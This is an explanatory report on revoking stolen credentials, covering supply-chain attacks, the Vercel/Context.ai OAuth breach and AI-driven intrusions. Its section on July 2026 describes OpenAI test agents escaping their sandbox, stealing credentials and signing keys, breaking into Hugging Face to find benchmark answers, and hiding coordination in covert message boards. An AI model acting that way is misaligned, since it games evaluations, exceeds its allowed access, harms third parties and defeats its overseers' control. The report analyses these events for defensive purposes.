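Far more organisations may have been exposed than are known to have lost secrets. Proulx reports that more than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to trivy-action, but only those that ran during the attack and used a compromised version would have executed the malicious code.

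According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, 45 of the 767 public repositories that researchers analysed (about 6%) had run compromised code. In five of those, the malicious code had direct access to secrets the owners had added, such as AWS or Docker Hub tokens. The sample does not include private repositories, where companies keep much of their code, so it can't show how many repositories were affected in total.

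LiteLLM's download figures give only a rough sense of the compromise's scale. At an average rate of 95 million a month, about 88,000 downloads would occur in 40 minutes. Many of these would be automated repeats or requests for older versions, so the number of affected organisations was probably much smaller. Some of the gateways holding the most keys were also unaffected. LiteLLM said that customers running its official Docker image were not affected, because the image specifies exact package versions and did not pick up the malicious ones.

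In April, the Internet Storm Center, a service that tracks attacks, reported that Cisco source code had been stolen in a breach linked to Trivy, and that CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, had confirmed a breach of the European Commission's cloud. Mandiant, the firm that investigated the Drift theft, estimated that the TeamPCP campaign had affected more than 1,000 environments at online software services. That figure covers several compromised tools, so it doesn't show how many organisations lost secrets through LiteLLM.

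On 2 July 2026, the FBI warned in *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* that criminals associated with the group were likely to use stolen data and credentials "long after the initial compromise". The Gainsight thieves had similarly tested tokens that were at least two years old. An organisation that ran the malicious code therefore cannot assume its keys are safe because a few months have passed without apparent misuse. The FBI advises rotating every build secret, publishing token and cloud credential that was accessible while the malicious code was available.

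It also recommends waiting, for example seven days, before installing a new version of any package. This wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined within an hour.

### Why OpenAI waited to revoke its certificates

The FBI also lists Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public software packages, among TeamPCP's malware. In May 2026, it infected two OpenAI employees' devices through TanStack, a common open-source library. OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum age for new packages, but neither device had the settings that would have prevented the download.

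According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, revoked user sessions and rotated all credentials across the affected repositories. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the stolen material.

Those repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. A code-signing certificate lets a computer check who made a program. A thief with the certificate and its private key could make a fake ChatGPT app appear to come from OpenAI. Unlike the signing keys stolen in July 2026, however, they would not let the thief make access tokens.

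OpenAI announced the replacement of its macOS certificate on 13 May but planned to fully revoke the old one on 12 June. Revoking it immediately could have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps. The delay gave users 30 days to install versions signed with the new certificate.

In the meantime, to limit what a thief could do with the old certificate, OpenAI worked to block further notarisation under it. Notarisation is Apple's process for checking Mac software. macOS would then block a newly made fake app by default, although a user could override the warning. OpenAI also reviewed earlier notarisations for unexpected software and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found malicious use.

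Like the team in the example, OpenAI replaced its certificate before revoking the old one. OpenAI's delay was easier to justify because a thief could not use the old certificate to obtain the new one, and because notarisation still protected most users. Revocation would also have been more disruptive for OpenAI, since it affected apps on customers' computers rather than a few build jobs that the company could repair itself.

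### Malware that monitored a stolen token

Revoking a GitHub token stolen by Mini Shai-Hulud could put the files on a developer's machine at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the security company Wiz found a background program that checked the stolen token every 60 seconds. If the token had been revoked, the program could try to delete the user's home directory. The program stopped running after 24 hours.

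Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* describes the same mechanism. The two analyses are good evidence of what the program could do, but not that it destroyed anyone's files. Snyk also found that the malware collected session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These may contain secrets that a developer pasted into a conversation, like the support cases in the Drift theft.

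Snyk advises disabling the malware's persistence mechanisms before rotating credentials. The software company Infinum prepared a similar plan, described in *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*. Infinum would have disconnected any infected machine from the network, copied its contents for investigators, and started replacing secrets only after confirming that the deletion program had no active trigger.

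However, disconnecting the machine does not affect the thief's copy of the token, which keeps working until someone revokes it. Copying a disk can take hours, and the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for only 40 minutes. A company can restore a deleted home directory from a backup, but it cannot undo the theft of credentials from everyone who installed a malicious package. If the stolen token can publish software and the machine has a recent backup, it is probably better to disconnect the machine, revoke the token within minutes, and investigate afterwards. Disconnecting the machine first should also prevent the deletion, because the program can no longer check with GitHub whether the token works, unless it treats a failed connection as a revocation.

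## The forgotten access grant in the 2026 Vercel breach

In spring 2026, an attacker broke into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies and maintains Next.js, a popular framework for building them. The attacker got in through access that one Vercel employee had granted to an outside AI product called AI Office Suite. Its AI agents built documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai launched the product in June 2025 for consumers who signed themselves up, and withdrew it in March 2026.

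### From a malware infection to customers' secrets

The earliest reported step is a malware infection in February 2026. According to Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), a Context.ai employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox before Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved logins, infected the computer. The stolen logins included those for Google Workspace and Supabase, a database service. Hudson Rock, which sells alerts about stolen logins, calls this infection the "highly probable" origin of the breach because it has no record of another infection at Context.ai. That is suggestive, but Context.ai has not confirmed it.

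Hudson Rock also found that the employee had opened administrative pages on Vercel. These pages belonged to Context.ai's own projects, which it hosted on Vercel as a customer. Hudson Rock presents the pages as a route into Vercel, but Vercel and Context.ai both describe a route through Google instead.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder got into the company's AWS environment in March and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some consumer users. One of those users was a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The intruder appears to have used that employee's token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

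According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment. Neither company has explained how a token for an outside application led to control of these accounts. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests single sign-on, credentials found in email or files, or another connected tool as possible routes. Whatever the route, the attacker now had derived access, so revoking Context.ai's grant would not necessarily have ended a session in the employee's Vercel account.

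Inside Vercel's systems, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, where many developers keep API keys and database passwords. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" to prevent anyone from reading it back, but they had to do this for each variable, and the attacker read variables that were not marked. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypted all variables in storage, but its systems could still decrypt the unmarked ones for display, so the encryption did not protect them. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that Vercel said on 20 April it would make the sensitive setting the default.

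Vercel found no evidence that the attacker read sensitive variables. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and other companies confirmed that nobody had tampered with Vercel's published packages. Tampered packages could have carried malicious code to users of Next.js. Vercel described the affected customers as a "limited subset", later added a small number of accounts, and has not published a total.

A seller using the name ShinyHunters asked $2 million for what they claimed was Vercel's source code, access keys and databases. Push Security (2026) treats much of this material as stolen, but Trend Micro lists the claims as unverified. Larsen, the Google analyst who also investigated the Drift theft, considered the seller "likely an imposter", according to CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*.

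### Why the grant outlived the product

Context.ai closed the AWS environment and withdrew the product after the March intrusion, but the access the employee had granted did not depend on those servers. Like Drift, the product stored its users' tokens on its maker's servers, as Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*. Closing them removes the application's copies of the tokens, but not Google's record of the grant or any copies already stolen. Context.ai confirms that the theft happened before the shutdown.

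Shutting down the servers before revoking the tokens can make revocation harder, because the standard revocation request must include the token. A company that has deleted its tokens can no longer revoke them one by one and would have to disable the application's registration or ask the issuer for help. Context.ai has not disclosed whether it revoked any tokens before the shutdown, or whether the thief had the client secret normally needed to renew them.

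Google required only the employee's consent and Vercel settings that allowed the access, so no contract between Vercel and Context.ai was needed. The missing contract may have affected who received a warning, though. In March, Context.ai informed one customer it had identified as affected. A list of business customers would not have included Vercel, because the employee had signed up alone.

Push Security thinks the employee probably tried the product and forgot about it. That is plausible, but neither company has said when the employee last used it, and Context.ai did not withdraw the product until after the intrusion. The grant may have been in regular use when the thief copied the token, so a policy of removing grants after 90 days without use could have missed it.

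### Who could have revoked it

Four parties could have cut off the access, but each had different information:

| Party | What it could see | What it could revoke |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | The applications connected to their own Google account | Their own grant |
| Vercel's Google administrator | The outside applications that staff had connected | The application's access to Vercel's accounts |
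| Context.ai | Its users' tokens and, from March, the intrusion | The tokens it held, for all users |
| Google | All grants to the application and the requests made under them | The application's access to every Google account |

The employee and the administrator could see that the grant existed, but had no sign that anyone had stolen its token. Context.ai had the best opportunity to revoke it. The company knew about the intrusion in March and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, but recognised the token theft only in April, after receiving information from Vercel. It could have revoked every token without proof of theft. It was withdrawing the product anyway, so revocation would have interrupted only work that the shutdown was already stopping. Salesloft and Salesforce had accepted much more disruption when they disconnected Drift from all its customers.

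Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from the Chrome Web Store on 27 March, before the disclosure, according to what the researcher Jaime Blasco told The Hacker News. The reason is not public. Push Security suggests that Google may have removed it as a precaution or at Context.ai's request.

Removing an extension from a store does not revoke the permissions its users have granted. This extension had its own grant to read users' Google Drive files, under a different application identifier from the one Vercel later published, so an administrator who searched only for the published identifier would have missed it. Borecraft (2026), a small technology site, reports Blasco as saying that Google had deleted the underlying account by 23 April.

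Vercel could also have prevented the grant, because Google lets administrators require approval before employees connect new applications. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the broad permissions, while Vercel stresses that the incident began at Context.ai. Each company has an interest in emphasising the other's part, but their accounts are compatible.

### The missing dates

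The public record has no date for the revocation of the stolen token, so the exposure window cannot be calculated.

| Event | Public date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the tokens | March 2026, before the shutdown | The day |
| Context.ai detects the intrusion | March 2026 | The day |
| First use of the token against Vercel | None | Trend Micro says March, but neither company gives a date |
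| Vercel detects the attacker | None | The date and what raised the alarm |
| Revocation of the token | None | The date and who revoked it |
| Public disclosure | 19 April 2026, by both companies | Nothing |

At least 19 days passed between the theft and the public warning, and some customers' secrets may have been circulating by then. One Vercel customer said that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key, and that he had stored the key only on Vercel. Trend Micro notes that OpenAI usually sends such warnings when a key appears somewhere public. This is one person's report, and it does not show that Vercel knew of the breach on that date.

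Hudson Rock had held the stolen Context.ai logins for more than a month when it published its findings. It argues that revoking them immediately would have prevented the whole attack. That is probably right if the attack began with the infection, but Hudson Rock does not say that it warned Context.ai.

It is also unclear whether and when the other users were notified. Context.ai said on 19 April that it had immediately worked to inform all affected customers. Three days later, PebbleFlow, which sells a competing product, complained in *A Roblox cheat, a month of silence, and an enterprise OAuth breach* (2026) that there was still no date for notifying the remaining users. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

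### How long leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the best-known figures on how long exposed credentials stay valid. GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and tokens, checks with the services concerned whether they work, and later retests the valid ones. Of the valid credentials it found in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026.

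The 64% covers only secrets that worked when GitGuardian found them and that it could test automatically, not all leaked secrets. Many leaked secrets fail one of those conditions. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. It has not published how many secrets it retested, and the sample consists of secrets in public code rather than grants like the one to Context.ai.

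The figures for later years suggest that owners who do not act early seldom act at all. GitGuardian reports that 77% of the valid secrets found in 2025 still worked, so almost a quarter had already stopped working. The share still working was 70% for 2024 and 66% for 2023. Of the 2022 secrets that still worked in January 2025, fewer than one in ten stopped working during the following year.

According to GitGuardian, owners leave leaked credentials active because they fear breaking something. A key may sit in several repositories, build systems and software images, and replacing it means finding every copy. Some owners also seem to mistake hiding a secret for revoking it. When GitGuardian studied image stores that companies had accidentally left open to the internet, about 18% became inaccessible within weeks, but in several cases the credentials inside still worked. Context.ai's shutdown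 likewise left credentials that still worked.

In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 warnings to 600 organisations whose private keys for website certificates had leaked. Fewer than 10% responded. The certificates were invalidated only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them. This is good evidence for giving issuers a way to act when owners do not.

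GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, and its report ends by offering a demonstration. The company also handles some of its figures loosely. In the report, long-lived secrets made up 60.4% of the policy breaches among customers of one GitGuardian product. A later article, GitGuardian (2026), gives this as 60.4% of "identities" holding such secrets, which is a different claim. The 64% figure is consistent across the company's publications, but outsiders cannot check it without the underlying data.

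### What an inventory would have changed

The same article argues that an organisation has to find its credentials before it can replace them with short-lived ones, a change it calls "impossible for secrets you can't see". Push Security, which sells a tool for tracking OAuth connections, also recommends regular audits.

Vercel already had a basic inventory in Google's administration console, which lists the outside applications with access to an organisation's accounts. Hudson Rock describes a search for the Context.ai grant that takes about a minute. But an administrator also needs a reason to look for a particular application, or a rule for deciding which ones to keep. Push Security finds an average of 17 AI applications connected to each organisation's Microsoft and Google accounts, few enough for one person to review. An administrator who questioned every unapproved application with "Allow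 All" permissions could have removed this grant before the theft.

After the theft, the list would have helped only once somebody raised an alarm, because it showed which application had access but not that a thief had copied a token. An inventory like this shortens the time to decide within the exposure window but does little to shorten the time to detect. A public warning from Context.ai in March would have let Vercel act within minutes, although the attacker may already have moved on to other accounts.

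Requiring approval for new applications would have blocked the grant without an inventory of connected applications. Old grants are harder to remove because an organization needs to know what users have already connected, which can cause delays. The University of York barred users from connecting new services in August 2024 but was only beginning to remove existing high-risk ones in April 2025, according to its *Removing high-risk app access to University Google accounts* (2025).

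When one party can cut off an application for everyone, as with Drift, access can be revoked quickly without each customer first making an inventory. The argument for an inventory is stronger when an organisation must remove one agent's access to many services. Push Security notes that, outside Google and Microsoft, this requires administrator rights in each service, which a company may lack if an employee set up the account. Some services also don't let administrators remove a user's grants.

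Vercel's customers had to know which secrets they had stored on Vercel and what each one opened, though they had no connection with Context.ai to find. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might have 500 to 1,500 to check. Vercel warned that deleting a project or an account was not enough, because the copied secrets could still open other systems.

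Even a complete list of Google grants omits the sessions that applications create themselves. Granola's *Post-Mortem*, for example, reports that 187 users of the AI note-taking application remained logged in after their organisations had removed or deleted their Google Workspace accounts. They could have continued reading their old meeting notes and transcripts until they logged out.

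## OpenAI's agents and the stolen signing keys of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. Nobody directed the attack. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for its answers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

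The agents escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a server that OpenAI ran to support the environment. Artifactory stores program packages and fetches new ones from the internet, and OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for it so that they could install what they needed. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Both ran with reduced safeguards so that the test would measure their full abilities.

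### What the revocation of 5 July closed

The agents stole administrator access to Artifactory before they reached Hugging Face. On 26 June at 20:15 UTC, they exploited a flaw in how the server renewed tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator token. OpenAI's timeline lists one administrator account created at 20:28 and another at 20:37, but the main text of the same report mentions only one. Any account they created was derived access, because it would have kept working if OpenAI had revoked only the token. The agents also installed plugins that let them run commands on the server.

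A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents kept their access for another seven days, until their traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July. The first alert came within about a day, before most of the exposure window, whereas at Drift most of the known window had passed before anyone noticed the theft. However, stopping that one run would not have removed the accounts, and the alert did not directly indicate a stolen credential.

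On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, the plugins and altered settings. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. It stopped giving new research jobs the shared credential, blocked the flawed renewal route and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a separate flaw.

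| What the agents had before 5 July | What OpenAI did | What the agents had by 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator token and at least one administrator account | Revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the renewal route | No administrator access, despite new attempts |
| The shared credential | Removed it from new research jobs | Anonymous access, including tokens valid for a year |
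| A message board made of files on the server | Erased it along with the old server | A new board made of folder names |
| Internet access through the server | Restricted the requests that agents could send | Internet access through a separate flaw |

The revocation worked against the credentials it covered. The agents did not regain administrator access until 13 July, when they exploited another flaw. But the rebuilt server still accepted some requests without a credential, which revocation cannot prevent. The agents used such requests to create folders and wrote messages in the folder names. They also obtained access tokens that belonged to no named user and lasted one year.

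In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response were not aware of the board's existence or importance, and they erased it only as a side effect of the rebuild.

The research model had trained while agents were using the first board, and OpenAI later found that its training had reinforced such unauthorised communication. New credentials did not change what the model had learned, so agents in the resumed tests were likely to look for another way to leave messages. They found one within about a day.

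### Credentials shared among hundreds of agents

On 10 July, an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that they worked and gave write access, then posted them on the message board for agents in other tests. OpenAI writes that the agent "reconstructed" the credentials, so a scanner that looks for complete tokens might have missed them. Agents in an unrelated experiment had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May. Like many of the leaked secrets GitGuardian retested, these had stayed valid because nobody had revoked them.

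About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The article draws on an independent review by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research. When so many agents share credentials, stopping the one that stole a credential achieves little, because its run may soon end anyway and the credential stays on the board.

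On 11 July, the agents posted credentials from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, 26 minutes after first getting a server to disclose them. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent in another test later took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

Revoking a shared credential works however many agents have copied it, because the issuer then refuses it from all of them. Finding any further access that the agents created with the credential before it was revoked is harder. Any of them could have done so, and if they all present the same credential, the logs may not show which agent made a request.

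From 9 to 13 July, the agents also stored credentials and attack files outside both companies, in an account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had entered that account with another leaked credential. Erasing the message board would have left these copies in place.

### One credential for many clusters

On 11 July, the agents used exposed user accounts to make Hugging Face's servers disclose production credentials. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) analyses a technical timeline Hugging Face published later that month. Delinea, which sells tools for managing credentials, divides the intrusion into twelve steps. In ten, the agents read something, and in the other two they used what they had read to make new tokens. This fairly describes how the agents moved between systems, although they needed software flaws to get in.

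One of the credentials was a database password with no expiry date. The agents logged in with it six minutes after taking full control of a server. They read from the database, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed it or copied it in bulk.

That evening, the agents read one stored object that held 136 keys. One key let new devices join Hugging Face's private network, and Delinea counts 181 enrolments over the campaign. Revoking that key may not cut off devices that have already joined, so defenders have to remove those devices as well.

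The object also held the credential for an internal connector, a service that links users and programs to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers that the company manages as one system. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for many clusters, with full administrator rights. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents used the credential at 22:43 UTC and gained administrator access to two clusters within one second.

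Delinea reports that the agents reached most of the other clusters that trusted the same credential. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged program that agents created in another. The accounts may differ because Delinea counts clusters that accepted the credential, while OpenAI counts only those where it could confirm what the agents did. Defenders have to plan for the larger number because they cannot assume that a thief left any available access unused.

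Defenders can disable a credential shared in this way with a single revocation, but every cluster then loses the connector at once. Hugging Face shut the connector down and began rebuilding it. If each cluster had its own credential, defenders could revoke a stolen one without interrupting the other clusters, and could tell from the logs which one the thief had used. The company would also have to store the credentials separately, because a thief who found them all in one object, like the one with 136 keys, could still get into every cluster.

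### Why revoking tokens does not stop a stolen signing key

The agents also found a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, and began signing their own tokens with it. SecureLayer7, a security company, first attributed these tokens to a weakness in signature checking, then corrected itself. The signatures were valid, so checking them could not reveal that the agents had made the tokens.

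Accounts differ on what the agents accessed with the forged tokens. Delinea, following Hugging Face's July timeline, reports that the tokens appeared only in requests for the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI's August report says an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a related cybersecurity test. OpenAI's account is probably more accurate because it is later and more specific, and OpenAI had no incentive to exaggerate the damage its agents had done.

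A defender who finds a forged token can tell every service to refuse it, but the thief can use the stolen key to make another. The issuer has no record of forged tokens, so it cannot revoke them in advance. Short token lifetimes do not help, because the thief chooses the expiry time.

The thief also chooses the other details in the token, such as the user it names and its audience (the service for which it is valid). *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, trackr.live's technical analysis of the intrusion, points out that an audience limit stops a thief from using a stolen token at a different service. A thief who has the signing key can get around this limit by making a token for each service.

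Some checks may still catch a forged token. If a service sends each token back to the issuer, the issuer can refuse any token it didn't issue, provided it checks its records and not only the signature. The network a token comes from may also help detection. Delinea shows that several of the stolen credentials came from networks where they had never been used before, and the same sign appeared in the Drift and Gainsight thefts. Delinea therefore overstates the problem when it argues that detection "has nothing to work with" because a forged token looks valid. Hugging Face has since promised tools that flag tokens from unexpected places.

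To end the thief's access, every service has to stop trusting the key. An issuer that replaces a signing key as routine maintenance does so gradually:

1. The issuer creates a new pair of keys and publishes the new public key beside the old one.
2. Services fetch the new public key, and the issuer starts signing with the new private key.
3. For a time, services accept tokens signed with either key, so users notice nothing.
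4. Once the last legitimate token signed with the old key has expired, the issuer withdraws the old public key.

After a theft, the thief can keep using the old key for as long as both keys work. Skipping this overlap shuts the thief out sooner, but it also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the old key. An application can recover by itself if it has a refresh token that the issuer keeps on record. If the old key also signed the refresh token, the user has to log in again. An automated job may have no user to log in, in which case it stops until an administrator gives it a new credential. Delinea calls replacing signing keys "a global, coordinated, breaking event" and thinks this is why teams put it off.

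The old key also stops working at different times in different places, because services keep their own copies of the issuer's public keys. Suppose a company's issuer withdraws a stolen key at 09:00. The mail service fetches the list of trusted keys every ten minutes, so it rejects forged tokens by 09:10. The database fetches the list every six hours and last did so at 08:00, so it accepts forged tokens until 14:00, including new ones the thief makes after the key is withdrawn.

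A customer who logs in at 09:05 receives a token signed with the new key, which the database does not recognise. According to trackr.live, many services fetch the key list again when they encounter an unknown key. If the database does this and discards its old list, the customer's first request also ends the thief's access. If it waits for the next scheduled update, it will reject the customer's token and keep accepting the thief's for almost five hours.

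A company can reduce the risk by keeping the signing key in special hardware or a cloud service that signs tokens on request but never releases the key. According to trackr.live, a thief who takes over a program with permission to request signatures can still obtain tokens. Defenders can stop this by revoking the permission, but they still have to deal with the tokens the thief has already obtained. trackr.live also recommends checking the contents of each token before signing it, so that a compromised program cannot get tokens for arbitrary users.

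### A signing key left behind at OpenAI

On 13 July, agents also stole the signing key of OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server. They forged an administrator token and used it to list the server's users, groups and permissions. OpenAI did not notice, and the server continued to trust the key.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test found signing material that the earlier activity had left in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The material included the encrypted key, what the agents needed to decrypt it, and code for making tokens. They made a new administrator token, and the server accepted it.

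These agents ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the agents' model as a relative of Astra, OpenAI's next model at the time. The agents of 13 July did not have to stay active or leave an implant (a program that keeps an attacker's access open), because the key preserved access for whichever agent found it next. A search for suspicious programs could therefore have missed the danger, which was a set of stored files.

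Replacing the key between 13 and 19 July would have made those files useless, but OpenAI had no specific reason to do so because it did not know about the theft. Replacing keys on a regular schedule can limit the damage from undetected theft, but OpenAI would have had to do it at least every six days to be sure of limiting it in this case. The flaw that had exposed the key was also still open, so agents might have stolen the replacement.

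At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by identities connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the active tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud secret store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. At 16:48 they created another Artifactory administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

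It took six days to detect the stolen key, but the agents gained some of their most valuable credentials in the hours after the alert. Agents work so fast that a response that would look quick in most break-ins can leave time for a second, larger theft.

### Revoking and rebuilding

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The responders also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and shut down six programs that agents had started in the cluster. Replacing the signing key would not have removed the accounts, because they were all derived access.

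OpenAI reinstalled the servers it knew the agents had compromised and began fully rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. It later removed Artifactory from the research environment, which also made the stolen key useless there because no service was left to accept tokens forged with it.

Unlike the defenders in the other cases, OpenAI could also shut down the agents that had stolen the credentials. It blocked ExploitGym, and by 23 July its teams reported that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family, although they found another active version on 29 July. Shutting down the agents did not invalidate the credentials they had copied to other services. OpenAI had the public files in the Organization 1 account removed, but someone else might already have copied them.

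At Hugging Face, the agents' activity ended at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut their network access. The company's tools had connected the warning signs earlier but had given the alert too low a priority to page the on-call team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company revoked and rotated the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised servers and started a wider rotation as a precaution. The company also advised users to rotate their access tokens.

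According to Delinea, the wider rotation covered network keys, cloud keys, database passwords and signing keys, even on clusters that the agents had never accessed. Hugging Face also wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution. These steps took considerable effort, but the first automated scan of the captured traffic had found only about a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered, because the agents had encoded the rest. If Hugging Face had rotated only the credentials found in that scan, it would have repeated the Trivy team's mistake of an incomplete rotation.

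Delinea argues that short-lived credentials would have made most of this rotation unnecessary, because they expire by themselves. Such credentials would have helped with the database password but done less against the main intrusion, in which the agents went from running commands on one server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. Some of the tokens they obtained along the way were valid for 24 hours, so those would not have expired in that time.

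Both companies needed to rebuild because revocation does not remove an attacker's programs. On eleven Hugging Face servers, the agents had started programs that restarted themselves if someone deleted them. A program like this can read new credentials as they arrive, so the order of rotation matters, as it did for Trivy. Rebuilding the servers removes the programs but does not disable a key the attacker has copied elsewhere. It also does not help if the company restores old files that contain a usable key, or if the new server has another flaw, as OpenAI's did in July.

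### How revoked credentials connected the two investigations

For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know that they were investigating the same agents. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could not tell which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the Organization 1 account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its own incident response. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the case in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The match was strong evidence that both companies were dealing with the same incident, because OpenAI's agents had collected credentials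 that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

The two companies could make this connection because Hugging Face had recorded which credentials it replaced and why, and because people at both companies compared their findings. The standard OAuth revocation request would not have revealed the connection, because the server returns the same success code whether the token was still valid or already invalid.

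## AI-assisted attacks on leaked secrets in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, attackers told AI agents to steal credentials, whereas OpenAI's agents had stolen them without being told to. Security vendors began to argue that people can no longer revoke a leaked credential before an agent uses it. There is some evidence that agents act this fast once they have found a valid credential, but the evidence on how soon after a leak they find it is much weaker.

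Many of the attacks involved ARTEX, an open-source program released on GitHub in July 2026. Its developer intended it for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone try to break into its systems to find weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents running on language models choose and carry out the steps. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and it lets people with little technical skill run several intrusions at once. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

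### What a leaked application secret permits

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, the same kind of credential as the client secret in the sales agent example. The thief in that example also needed a refresh token, but an application secret can be enough by itself when the application acts in its own name rather than for a user. An administrator gives such an application permissions in the company's tenant (its separate area of Microsoft's cloud), and the application exchanges its secret for access tokens whenever it needs them. Because no person logs in, changing passwords does not stop a thief, and no second factor is required.

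Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a GitGuardian-sponsored article by one of the company's employees, gives the timing of one such attack. An agent searched public GitHub, found an application's secret and signed in to the victim's tenant as that application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store keys and passwords. Some of its requests to the vault had failed at first, but it corrected them without help in about 28 seconds.

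Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that attackers in one case also took data from storage accounts and used the victim's Azure AI services. From 28 October, Microsoft saw sign-ins to tenants from a single IP address, made with stolen application credentials that were still valid.

Deleting the leaked secret prevents an intruder from getting new tokens with it, but the owner also has to rotate everything the vault held and look for any other access the intruder gained through it. The FBI lists adding credentials to existing OAuth applications among the ways ARTEX users keep their access. Microsoft lets an application have several secrets at once so that its owner can add a new one before removing the old one. A secret added by an attacker works as well as the owner's and remains valid after the owner deletes the leaked one, so defenders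 need to review every secret the application has.

An application secret can also give an attacker access to more than one company, because a supplier's application may have permissions in every customer's tenant. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up an attack on ConnectWise, a software supplier, and then misused application credentials across Microsoft 365 customers.

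The size of that campaign is uncertain. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customer tenants. In the version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later, the attack led to "attempted sign-ins" at that number of tenants. The narrower wording is safer, so the figure is best read as the number of tenants the attackers tried to sign in to.

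### From exposure to first misuse

The five minutes in the Microsoft case run from the start of the agent's search to the theft of data. They exclude the time the secret had already spent on GitHub, which could have been an hour or several years. Defenders need to know how long a secret is public before someone first uses it, because that is the time they have to act. The sponsored article in Help Net Security claims that this interval "is what changed", but the case it relies on doesn't measure it.

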